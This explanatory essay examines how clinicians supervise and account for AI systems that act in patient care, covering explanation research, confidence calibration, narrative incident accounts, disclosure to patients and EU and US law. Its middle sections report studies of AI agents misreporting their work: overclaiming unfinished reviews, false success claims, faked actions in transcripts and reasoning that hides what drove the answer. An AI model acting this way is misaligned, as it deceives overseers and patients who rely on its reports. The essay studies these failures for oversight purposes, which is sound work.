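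Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support for their conclusion that reasoning helps doctors spot the AI's errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists adopted the diagnosis 30.4 percent of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6 percent of the time with the standard output. Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning may have come from the AI's greater accuracy, since it was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75 percent when it did not. The advantage remained after one statistical adjustment for this difference, but disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases in which the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format.

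The list of five diagnoses did the most harm. When its top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists adopted it in 63 to 80 percent of cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list looks complete, so doctors stop considering other diagnoses.

Other recent experiments show small average gains or none:

- In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised the accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9 percent with plain AI to 82.7 percent. Thirty-four of them improved and 20 got worse.
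- Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a pregnancy from a scan. The AI's estimate cut their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Explanations that compared the scan with similar earlier ones brought it to 14.3, a difference that could be chance. They did make the clinicians more confident.
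- *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 87.7 percent with the AI's prediction and 88.5 percent with an explanation added, again too close to call. The review rated fewer than one in six of its studies as having a low risk of bias.

None of these averages separates right advice from wrong, but an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured the two separately. Explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent, but they didn't help participants catch more mistakes. Participants corrected wrong advice 37.7 percent of the time with explanations and 40.0 percent without them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations made participants more confident but no more accurate, compared with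 seeing the AI's answer alone. Unearned confidence is a particular problem in a supervisor because it gives her less reason to recheck the AI's work.

Explanations sometimes help. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, cites a study in which explanations improved clinicians' combined score for accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. It also reports that people relied on AI too much when explanations were very reassuring or time was short. Experience may offer some protection. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin disease in which explanations increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice.

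Showing the evidence similarly helps supervisors correct their own mistakes but also leads them to accept some of the AI's. In the skin-disease experiment by Chanda and colleagues, doctors judged whether the passages the AI cited supported its answer. When the doctor was wrong and the AI right, doctors switched to the AI's answer 77 percent of the time if they saw support and 34 percent if they didn't. When the doctor was right and the AI wrong, they kept their own answer only 35 percent of the time if they saw support and 92 percent if they didn't. Trusting supported answers was reasonable, since the AI was right on 93 percent of the questions where most raters saw support and 66 percent of the others, but it made doctors more likely to accept wrong answers with convincing citations.

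### Confidence and calibration

A confidence figure seems to tell a supervisor where to look, but it does so only if the figures mean what they say. A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right:

P(right | confidence = c) = c

If an AI gives answers with 90 percent confidence in 100 cases, about 90 of those answers should be right. If only 70 are, a doctor who skims the cases expecting 10 errors will have 30 to catch.

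To measure how well a system's confidence matches its accuracy, researchers group its answers into bands of similar confidence. They find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each band, then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more cases. For *MedJev* (2026), a model that classifies medical images, the average gap was about six percentage points. The model was right in 62 percent of all cases. Among the 14 percent of cases where it was most confident, it was right 93 percent of the time. A clinic could let the model answer only those cases, but clinicians would then have to handle the other 86 percent.

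Even a perfectly calibrated confidence rating may not help a supervisor choose which cases to check. An AI that is right in 80 percent of cases would be perfectly calibrated if it displayed "80 percent" every time. Some current models show nearly the same confidence on every case and are not calibrated either. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026), three models gave average confidence ratings between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5, and the ratings barely changed between cases that dermatologists found easy and hard. A rule that sent low-confidence cases to a doctor would therefore miss many of the difficult ones. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), a model working alone rated its confidence 10 out of 10 on every case it got wrong.

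Even good confidence figures may not improve decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites earlier work in which showing people a model's confidence helped them decide how far to trust it, but did not by itself improve the decisions that the people and the model made together.

An advisory system could instead offer a suggestion only when it is fairly certain. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) argues for this approach because clinicians have to verify each suggestion. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested withholding predictions from 259 clinicians treating breathless patients. The researchers knew the right diagnoses, so they could hide all the AI's wrong predictions, along with a few right ones. In place of each hidden prediction, clinicians saw a message that the model "defers to you".

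On these decisions, clinicians chose the right treatment 62 percent of the time without AI and 50 percent when they saw the wrong predictions. Hiding the predictions raised accuracy only to 55 percent, although the remaining gap could be chance. The clearer problem was that, with the predictions hidden, clinicians failed to give a needed treatment in 42 percent of cases, compared with 31 percent without AI. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though each had ticked a box confirming that it wasn't one. A supervisor who receives an escalated case could make the same mistake, so the escalation message should say that the question is still open.

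### The override rate that fell from 87 to 33 percent

Medical Economics' *AI isn't a black box* (2026), an article by the chief executive of Zyter|TruCare, reports a far more striking benefit. It says physicians in a peer-reviewed study overrode 87 percent of an AI's recommendations at first, but only 33 percent once the AI showed its confidence and reasoning.

The figures match those of Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*, whose first author works for the same company. No physician overrode anything in that study. The researchers took 6,689 old records of patients with cardiovascular disease and had a language model, Qwen 2.5, produce a diagnosis for each. The model also rated its own confidence and how clearly it had explained itself. A formula then scored each diagnosis:

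score = w₁ × confidence + w₂ × similarity + w₃ × length

Similarity measures how closely the AI's diagnosis matched the one already in the record, and the length term favours diagnoses of 30 to 100 characters. The weights w and the pass mark depended on the model's rating of its own clarity. The researchers counted an "override" whenever the score fell below the pass mark. The override rate fell from 87 to 33 percent because they adjusted the weights and the pass mark and refined the model.

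Confident diagnoses were bound to do well, because confidence is part of the score. With the settings for the clearest explanations, the formula would accept a diagnosis with full marks for confidence and length even if its similarity to the recorded diagnosis were only 0.2, because it would score 0.76 and the pass mark is 0.55. Yu and colleagues say that a comparison with real physicians' overrides is still to come, but they also write about clinicians' acceptance and trust, so the article's mistake is understandable.

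Even if real doctors had overridden the AI less often, their decisions might not have improved. Suppose an AI worker makes 100 decisions, ten of them wrong. A doctor overrides 20, correcting eight errors and replacing 12 right decisions with wrong ones, which leaves 14 wrong decisions. After the clinic adds explanations, she overrides only eight. If all eight were wrong, two wrong decisions remain. If only one was wrong, she has replaced seven right decisions with wrong ones, and 16 wrong decisions remain.

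Counting overrides also misses how doctors use advice they reject. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians difficult cases with AI advice that was often poor. Those who saw a single recommended treatment chose an optimal one in 56 percent of decisions, which was not significantly better than the 47 percent they achieved without AI. Following every recommendation would have produced only 32 percent. When the advice was poor, many chose a treatment close to the recommended one, and these choices were far more likely to be optimal than choices further away. A count would record them as overrides, even though the advice had probably shaped them.

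### Operational understanding or the full reasoning?

Ong and colleagues propose judging explanations by whether they give the clinician "operational understanding". She needs to understand a system's decisions well enough to use it safely and to disengage it when she should, much as pilots switch to a lower level of automation when they lose track of what it is doing. This doesn't require knowing how a neural network works, and more detail can overwhelm her or give her unwarranted trust in the output. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, also ask what an explanation should enable a clinician to do, and warn that a persuasive explanation may be little evidence that a prediction is dependable.

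By this standard, the line about the drip is the most useful one on the night doctor's screen because it gives her a reason to take over, while the general remark about bowel surgery gives her a reason to leave the system running. But designers can't tell from the standard which explanations will meet it. One of Ong and colleagues' examples, highlighting the pixels that contributed to a decision, is much like the heatmaps that failed in the *JAMA* study. The experiments described here all concerned advice. None tested a display of what an AI worker was doing at that moment, so the case for such displays rests mainly on aviation.

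Others think clinicians need much fuller reasons. *AI agents in Alzheimer's disease management* asks for a written justification that covers the key clinical features, the supporting evidence and plausible alternatives, though it accepts that clinicians don't have to follow every computational step. It would require the fullest explanations for high-risk treatments and accept less for low-risk screening. Clinicians interviewed for *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, wanted to know why a system had flagged a patient as high risk before deciding whether to act. The study adds that they must be able to justify such decisions to themselves and to their patients.

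This is a serious argument, because a supervisor who is accountable for a decision needs reasons she can defend, and "the system was 90 percent sure" is not enough. Full reasoning can also expose a mistake. If the AI worker had ruled out bleeding because of a normal blood count, a doctor who knew that the sample was taken before the operation would see the error at once. But the radiologists in Spitzer's study did not reject more wrong diagnoses when they could read the reasoning, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision.

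Explanations also take time to read. The supervisors in the g-AMIE study often deleted the AI's justifications when they shortened its notes, although they may have found them useful first. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* warns that under time pressure, an explanation can anchor people to the AI's view of the problem and make them worse at detecting errors. The night doctor would probably do best with an alert that shows the state of the drip at the top and keeps the reasoning one click away, while a doctor approving a course of chemotherapy has good reason to read the whole explanation.

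Clinicians' preferences are a poor way to choose between explanation formats. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, showed 22 general practitioners the same kind of AI reasoning as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The doctors trusted and liked the highlighted text most, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. A clinic would learn more by planting wrong decisions among the AI worker's output and counting, for each format, how many of them its supervisors catch and how many right decisions they overturn.

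## Who is owed an account of what the AI did?

Suppose the night doctor's patient survives his bleed but spends two weeks in intensive care. His daughter asks why nobody came to him for an hour. The doctor can describe what she did after she read the alert at 01:50. An AI worker was making the decisions about his drip for the fifty minutes before that, and she has to account for those decisions too.

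Other people may ask for an account too, and each wants something different from it:

| Who asks | What they need | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| The patient or family | What happened, what it means for him, and what the hospital will do about it | Why nobody noticed the bleeding, and whether it will do lasting harm |
| The next clinician | The patient's present state, and who or what is in control | He had 1.2 litres of fluid, which dilutes the blood and lowers the next blood count. The AI worker is off |
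| The team reviewing a death or near miss | What the system and the staff knew at each step | Why no alert came before 01:40, and which other patients have the same limits |
| A court or regulator | Who authorised what, and proof that the record is complete | Who set the limits, which software version was running, and whether anyone could have altered the log |

Hospitals already review deaths and mistakes at morbidity and mortality conferences. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes clinicians at these meetings asking what they knew at each step and why somebody did or did not order a test. A patient's daughter doesn't need that much detail, and a court may need more. The accounts can differ in length, but they should all rest on the same record so that they don't contradict each other.

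### Reasons the supervisor never had

A doctor who makes a decision herself can usually give her reasons, though she may misremember them or tidy them up. If she approves an AI's draft, she at least had reasons for signing it. *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* argues that a doctor who uses AI must also explain the factors behind its suggestion and why she adopted or rejected it. At A3, where the AI worker acts within limits, there is no suggestion for her to adopt or reject. She may have reasons for the limits, but not for what the AI did to this drip at 01:20.

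The clearest description of this position comes from five finance workers Lee interviewed, who had to tell customers whether an automated system had approved their loans. Lee calls such a worker an "explainer-of-record". One said of customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Another had seen two people in very similar situations get opposite answers, and could only say that he didn't know why and was sorry. The six doctors among Lee's 16 interviewees still made the final decision, and wanted explanations mainly to check the AI against their own judgement.

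These workers wanted an explanation a customer could use, such as which factors had led to the refusal and what would change it. They also wanted a way to correct the system. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed natural disasters or trouble with medical insurance, circumstances the system gave them little way to consider. In some of the management jobs Lee studied, the workers themselves had to justify their decisions when they departed from the AI's recommendation, but not when they followed it.

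Each arrangement in the study occurred mainly in one industry, so Lee can't separate the effect of the arrangement from the effect of working in a bank. The study also didn't include any customers or patients. Still, the position of a doctor at A3 is more like that of the loan officers than that of the doctors Lee interviewed.

### The parts of a narrative explanation

What the supervisor can offer is a narrative explanation, an account in time order that someone else can check. It has seven parts, and most of them don't depend on anyone's knowledge of how the AI reasons:

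| Part | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|
| What the AI was asked and permitted to do | The instructions and operating limits in force at the time |
| What it saw | The readings and records it received, with their times |
| What it did, and when | A log of its actions |
| Which options it rejected | The log, if the system records them |
| What the supervisor saw and did | Records of the alerts she opened, and her own account |
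| What followed | The patient's chart |
| What remains unknown | The person writing the account |

The following example is invented. The night doctor might write it for the review team:

> The AI worker was managing fluids for 22 surgical patients. It could change each drip up to a set maximum, and had to alert me when a drip reached that maximum. It received heart rate and blood pressure every minute. It had no blood count for the patient who bled, because nobody had taken one since his operation. At 01:00 his blood pressure fell and the system sped up his drip. It did this four more times, reached the maximum at 01:40 and alerted me. The log shows that each time, it scored waiting five minutes and alerting me early lower than speeding up the drip. The log does not mention bleeding, because the system had no way to record a suspected cause. I was with another patient and read the alert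 at 01:50. At first his blood pressure reassured me. At 01:54 I switched the drip to manual. At 02:00 I examined him, ordered blood and called the surgeon, who found a bleeding vessel. He is now in intensive care. We do not know why the system scored an early alert so low, or whether he would have avoided intensive care if I had come sooner.

This account explains the system's behaviour only where a rule provides the reason. The alert came at 01:40 because the limits required an alert at the maximum rate, a rule the hospital can change tomorrow. The account doesn't explain why the system gave more fluid instead of sending an early alert. Asking the AI worker would be an easy way to fill that gap.

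### Can the AI supply the story?

A language model asked what an AI system did and why will answer fluently, but it may misstate what the system did or give reasons that had nothing to do with the decision.

Most of the evidence on misstated actions comes from software, where programmers hand long tasks to coding agents and then read the agents' reports. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 of these reports with records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent. They also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected when users challenged them, and 69 percent of those overstated the agent's success. One agent reported that it had fixed a database. It had changed the code, but the user restarted the server and saw the same errors. The agent checked its new routine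 only after the user challenged it, and found that the routine threw away every instruction it was supposed to run. The researchers built an automatic checker that was good at detecting such reports, but it needs a record of what the agent did to compare with the report.

Reports also leave things out. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found that coding agents' final reports mentioned about one action in eleven. A typical session had 59 actions, so any summary has to omit most of them. More worryingly, when an agent had departed from its stated plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than what the agent had done. This result concerns the order and type of actions, so it doesn't show that the agents misreported the outcome. But a team reviewing a death would particularly want to know where the AI worker departed from its plan.

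*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether agents admit to unfinished work. It had 12 models review sets of files, each small enough for the model to handle at once. In 68 percent of runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 53 percent of those incomplete runs it explicitly claimed to have read everything, and in another 28 percent it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of the faults the researchers had planted, compared with 32 percent for agents that had opened every file.

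Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates don't apply to all work. But reading a long medical chart is a similar task. A hospital shouldn't accept "I reviewed the full record" from an AI worker without checking which documents it opened.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation states what in fact produced the decision, is harder to test. Researchers can't simply look up the real reason, so they change the case and see whether the answer changes. If a model cites a finding as a reason, they remove that finding and ask again:

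faithfulness score = cited findings whose removal changes the answer / all cited findings

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tests whether the concepts a model cites in support of its answer affect that answer. In one example, about a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, GPT-4o-mini cited five concepts. Removing the heart defect changed the answer, but removing the cleft palate did not. Three of the five concepts affected the answer, for a score of 0.6. The average across six models and 150 medical exam questions was only 0.23. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. Blanking out the part of the question behind a reasoning step changed the answer about 10 percent of the time.

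The method probably exaggerates the problem. If a diagnosis rests on several findings, any of which would be enough, removing one won't change the diagnosis even if the model used them all. This could also explain an odd result in Bolla and colleagues' study, where right answers had lower scores than wrong ones (0.21 against 0.40), since easy cases may contain more evidence than the diagnosis needs. The researchers suspect instead that models reach right answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

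Another kind of test avoids this difficulty by planting a cause for the model's answer. Afolabi and colleagues added a hint to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option in 74 to 85 percent of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. A doctor reading an explanation that left out the hint would have seen medical arguments for an answer that the model had, in most cases, taken from the hint.

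Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a larger test of this kind on 12 open-weight models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it in 40 to 90 percent of cases, depending on the model. Young also cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which the rates were 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. In Young's test, a rough keyword count found acknowledgements in about 88 percent of the reasoning texts but only 29 percent of the final answers. A hospital that stores only the final answers would therefore lose many of these acknowledgements.

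*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, so these tests may also be too harsh. Its own experiments used small models, and most of the models in the medical tests are now old. Newer models may do better, but a supervisor still couldn't tell from the text alone whether a model's stated reasons produced its answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a stated reason can be complete and medically correct without having caused the answer. Asking a second model to explain the first one's decision doesn't solve this. In Bolla and colleagues' study, pairs of models gave the same answer 81 percent of the time, but their lists of reasons overlapped by only 9 percent.

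### A record the AI does not write

The flight recorders on Air France 447 recorded what the aircraft did without relying on the pilots' account, but not what the pilots believed. A log of an AI worker's actions has the same strength and limit. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw this contrast for coding agents, which write their own plans and reports while the software around them records each action as it happens.

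A hospital should protect that independence by keeping the log somewhere the AI worker can't write to, because AI agents have faked actions in their transcripts. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, which found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from agents that expected a grader to read them.

A log can also record the options a system chose from. Bao and colleagues built Decision2Care, an experimental agent for emergency and intensive care. At each step, a model receives the information gathered so far and a question with fixed answers, such as which examination to do next. It returns a probability for every answer instead of generating text. A separate program then applies fixed rules to the probabilities. For example, it carries out the most probable action, and it orders a particular blood test if the probability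 that the patient needs it is at least 0.5. The log stores the question, the information available, all the probabilities and the rule.

One patient had abdominal pain soon after gallbladder removal. From the history alone, the system still gave an inflamed gallbladder a probability of 0.89, and gave a blood clot in the lung, the true cause, only 0.05. In the log, the clot's probability rises to 0.45 after an abdominal scan and 0.96 after a chest scan. A reviewer can also delete a result and rerun the decision within seconds, which amounts to a faithfulness test on a single patient's case.

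Bao and colleagues tested the system on the records of 546 past emergency admissions covering 12 diseases. It diagnosed 86.5 percent of them correctly, while an agent built on three different language models scored between 86.1 and 91.7 percent. For patients with an inflamed pancreas, deleting the two enzyme tests that doctors use to diagnose the condition cut accuracy by 54 percentage points, but deleting any other source of information made no difference.

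Decision2Care was highly confident in 269 of the cases and wrong in four of them. The researchers traced each error to one imaging report. In three cases, the system reached the right diagnosis once they removed the report. In the fourth, the patient had an inflamed pancreas, but an ultrasound report described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis", an inflamed gallbladder. The system adopted that diagnosis and never ordered the enzyme tests. A review team could act on a finding like this, for instance by requiring those tests whenever an ultrasound is the only evidence.

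The test shows that someone can trace errors this way, at least on old records, but the researchers did the tracing themselves. They didn't test whether a hospital's review team would find more errors with the log, how long that would take, or whether patients would benefit, and they call for prospective studies.

The log also leaves part of the decision unexplained. A reviewer can see that a chest scan raised a probability from 0.45 to 0.96, but not how the model turned the words of the report into that number. The system considers only the options it was given, so a cause that nobody listed never gets a probability. The invented log likewise had no entry for bleeding.

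### What to tell the patient

Before anything goes wrong, a clinician has to decide whether to tell patients about the AI. Patients disagree about whether they want to know. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient compared the doctor to a plumber, whose tools he wouldn't ask about. Another wanted to know when AI had influenced the doctor's opinion. *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* cites research in which most patients favoured disclosure, but clinicians in its own focus groups were much less keen. They worried about paperwork and pointed out that they still made the decisions.

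The plumber comparison and the clinicians' argument both depend on a professional doing the job with a tool. If the plumber stayed at home and sent a machine, the customer would probably want to know. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* sensibly suggests telling patients when AI meaningfully influences their diagnosis or treatment, or when it deals with them directly. An A3 renewal service does both. The law already requires disclosure in some places.

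Disclosing the use of AI may reduce patients' trust. In *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, a survey, AI involvement didn't change how likely people said they were to follow a recommendation, but they had less trust in clinicians who used AI to make predictions. The clinician's explanation can be short. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* suggests saying what the tool estimated, that someone checked the inputs, and whether the patient differs from the people on whom developers tested the tool. A supervisor at A3 should mention the check only if somebody did it.

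When a patient is harmed, doctors can follow existing guidance on honesty. The General Medical Council's *Openness and honesty when things go wrong* tells UK doctors to speak to the patient as soon as possible, without waiting for an investigation to finish. They should say clearly what they have and have not established, and explain anything still uncertain. They must also apologise and offer a remedy if there is one. In the United States, AHRQ's *Module 5* calls for the first conversation within 60 minutes of identifying the event and treats disclosure as a series of conversations. If staff can't answer a question, AHRQ advises them to promise to come back with the answer.

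The wording matters as well. Society of Hospital Medicine's *Harm Communication* (2025) recommends "we gave you the wrong dose" over "a wrong dose was given". "The AI gave your father too much fluid" has a similar fault, because it leaves out the people who put the AI in charge of the drip. When the reason is unknown, the night doctor might say something like this, which is also invented:

> "For forty minutes our computer system gave your father more and more fluid before it called me. We had set it to call a doctor only when the drip reached its maximum. I am sorry. We know what it measured and did, but we don't know why it didn't call me sooner, or whether an earlier call would have kept him out of intensive care. We are going to run his readings through it again, and I will ring you on Thursday to tell you what we found, even if we found nothing."

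A doctor telling a patient's family what happened should not repeat the AI's explanation of its actions as fact. The General Medical Council asks doctors to share what they know and believe to be true about what went wrong and why, and an explanation the AI generated afterwards doesn't meet that standard until someone has tested it. If the family asks for the AI's explanation, the doctor can give it and add that nobody has confirmed it.

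Running the case again may settle the matter. If the system answers differently each time, though, she can only say that the hospital doesn't know and may never know. The daughter could then fairly ask why the hospital gave such decisions to a system whose reasons it can't establish. The people at the hospital who made that choice should be able to explain it.

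## What does the law require, and who answers for harm?

If the night doctor's patient had died, his daughter might have taken her question about the fluid system to a lawyer. Regulation sets out what makers and hospitals must do before such a system goes into use, while liability law determines who pays after it has hurt someone. Most liability law is older than AI workers, and courts have only begun to apply it to them.

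### What the EU AI Act demands

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Others are listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers sensitive uses in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. An AI worker that adjusts a patient's drip would normally count as a medical device.

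Three articles matter most to a supervisor:

| | Who must comply | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | The company that makes the system | A design that lets people oversee it effectively | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for medical devices |
| Article 26 | The hospital or clinic that uses it | Overseers who have the competence, training, authority and support they need | The same dates |
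| Article 86 | The hospital or clinic that uses it | An explanation of the AI's role in a decision, if the affected person asks | Annex III uses only, from a disputable date |

*Article 14*, in the official text published by the European Commission, lists what the system must enable its overseers to do. They must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output "in any particular situation". They must also have a stop button or something similar that halts the system "in a safe state", which for a drip or an insulin pump can't simply mean switching it off.

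Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which is a modest requirement. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had all taken a course on AI, but flawed advice still misled them. A maker might satisfy the wording with an on-screen warning, which would probably change little.

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each case. Oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, and overseers get the listed powers "as appropriate and proportionate". Supervision by exception seems to fit this easily. An audit alone is more doubtful, because a doctor who reads a decision a month later never had the chance to disregard it. The Act requires prior approval for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, but has no similar rule for medicine. Nobody may act on a biometric match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed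 it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

Article 26 requires overseers to have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as quoted in *The EU AI Act* (2026), a guide for healthcare facilities by Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues. Of these, hospitals are most likely to neglect authority. The Nevada nurse who refused to give fluids was competent to overrule the AI's alert but lacked the authority to do so. A European hospital that put its overseers in that position would have trouble showing that it complied.

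The hospital must also follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months, which is short for medicine because patients often sue years after an injury. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, an employer must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them in the workplace. Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU study in which only 26 percent of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

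### A right to an explanation that misses most patients

Article 86 seems to answer the daughter's question. People can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, according to the text reproduced in RGPD's *Article 86*. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

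But the right covers only the uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency triage and decisions about who is eligible for public healthcare. A patient whom an AI gave low priority in triage could therefore invoke it. The right doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, which excludes the drip and probably most AI that diagnoses or treats people. So the article doesn't help the patients in whose care an AI worker acts most directly.

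They may do better under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which gives people rights over significant decisions that a computer makes alone, as an A3 system does. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that Article 86 "lingers in the shadow" of the older GDPR right and may have limited practical effect.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices, according to National Law Review. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay as covering most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it arguably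 started on the original date. But a hospital can explain a system only if its maker has made it explainable, and the maker's duty to do that has not started.

The Act may also fit AI workers badly once it does apply. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out that an AI agent isn't necessarily high-risk, because the category depends on what a system is for. A clinic might buy a general office agent with no medical purpose and use it to renew prescriptions. The Act can treat an organisation that gives a system a new high-risk purpose as the system's provider, so the clinic could take on the maker's duties, which few clinics could carry out.

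Gardhouse and colleagues argue more broadly that the Act assumes systems with stable risks and clear boundaries, and that its approach to oversight poorly suits agents meant to work largely without people. The criticism is persuasive, but it applies less to a renewal service with fixed limits than to an agent that plans its own work. Article 14's list of powers would still be a reasonable specification for the renewal clinic's controls.

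### Where US device law draws its line

The US has no equivalent of Article 14. Whether federal regulators examine a clinical AI system depends first on whether it is a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act, a law of 2016, exempts software that supports a professional's decisions if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It works from medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
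- It makes recommendations to a health professional, and not to the patient.
- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

In January 2026 the FDA somewhat relaxed its reading of these conditions, including for software that offers a single recommendation when only one makes clinical sense.

An A1 renewal assistant that reads the chart and explains the basis for its recommendations could qualify for the exemption. The same software would have difficulty qualifying at A3, because it sends the order before any professional has seen the basis for it. The exemption in device law therefore roughly follows the distinction between advice and delegated action, although an A2 system may or may not qualify, depending on what the doctor can check.

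Congress based the fourth condition for exempting this software on the theory that a doctor who can see the reasons will catch the mistakes. In the experiments on explanations, doctors mostly missed them. The exemption may still be sensible, since examining every piece of advisory software would be slow and expensive, but it provides less protection than its wording implies.

The FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework, as Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the agency to keep its present approach to generative AI. It also opposes requirements to monitor products after they go on sale if those requirements add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to do that monitoring, because hospitals find it hard to spot flaws in a system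 whose workings they can't see.

### State law on disclosure, prescribing and licences

States regulate the practice of medicine, so much of the law on AI workers comes from them. When a California clinic uses generative AI to write to patients about their health, it must include a notice that AI produced the message and instructions for reaching a person. The clinic can omit the notice if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. A doctor who clicks through a hundred drafts in ten minutes might therefore remove the patient's only warning while barely checking the messages. Utah's draft law would handle this better because it defines meaningful review more strictly.

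California also has a law, SB 1120, on how health insurers may use AI to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. It leaves the decision to deny care on medical grounds to a doctor or other qualified professional. An AMA issue brief called it the only state law of its kind at the time. Illinois went further in 2025 and barred AI from making therapeutic decisions in mental healthcare, but it still lets therapists use AI for administrative work.

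States are moving in different directions on AI prescribing. Utah waives particular rules for its pilots. In Congress, Representative David Schweikert proposed in January 2025 to let an AI system count as a prescriber where a state permits it and the FDA has authorised the system. Doctors' organisations are resisting such changes. *Resolution 1 (A-26)*, submitted to the AMA in March 2026, asked it to draft model laws under which AI could not replace a physician in prescribing or managing care. It also sought to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". It cites a news story about Doctronic, the company in the Utah pilot. The AMA has since adopted a policy that AI can't hold a physician's licence, according to its article *Who can be licensed as a physician?*.

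A professional licence certifies knowledge and gives a board someone to question, restrict or strike off. An AI system can lose its authorisation, but the people responsible for it can still release another version. Licensing the AI would therefore add little unless the licence also bound the company responsible for it.

### Is an AI worker like a nurse practitioner?

American law already has rules for doctors who answer for other clinicians' decisions. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants examine patients, diagnose and prescribe. More than half the states let nurse practitioners work without a supervising doctor, and the rest require a written agreement with one. Physician assistants usually work under some form of supervision or collaboration. Some states limit how many of these clinicians a doctor may supervise, or require the doctor to review a share of their charts.

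An A3 renewal service looks similar on paper. It has a written scope, a named doctor and a monthly sample. The resemblance is useful, because it shows that medicine can accept a doctor's oversight without her signature on every decision. But the supervision of clinicians relies on several things that an AI worker lacks:

| | Nurse practitioner or physician assistant | AI worker |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | A board can suspend it | None |
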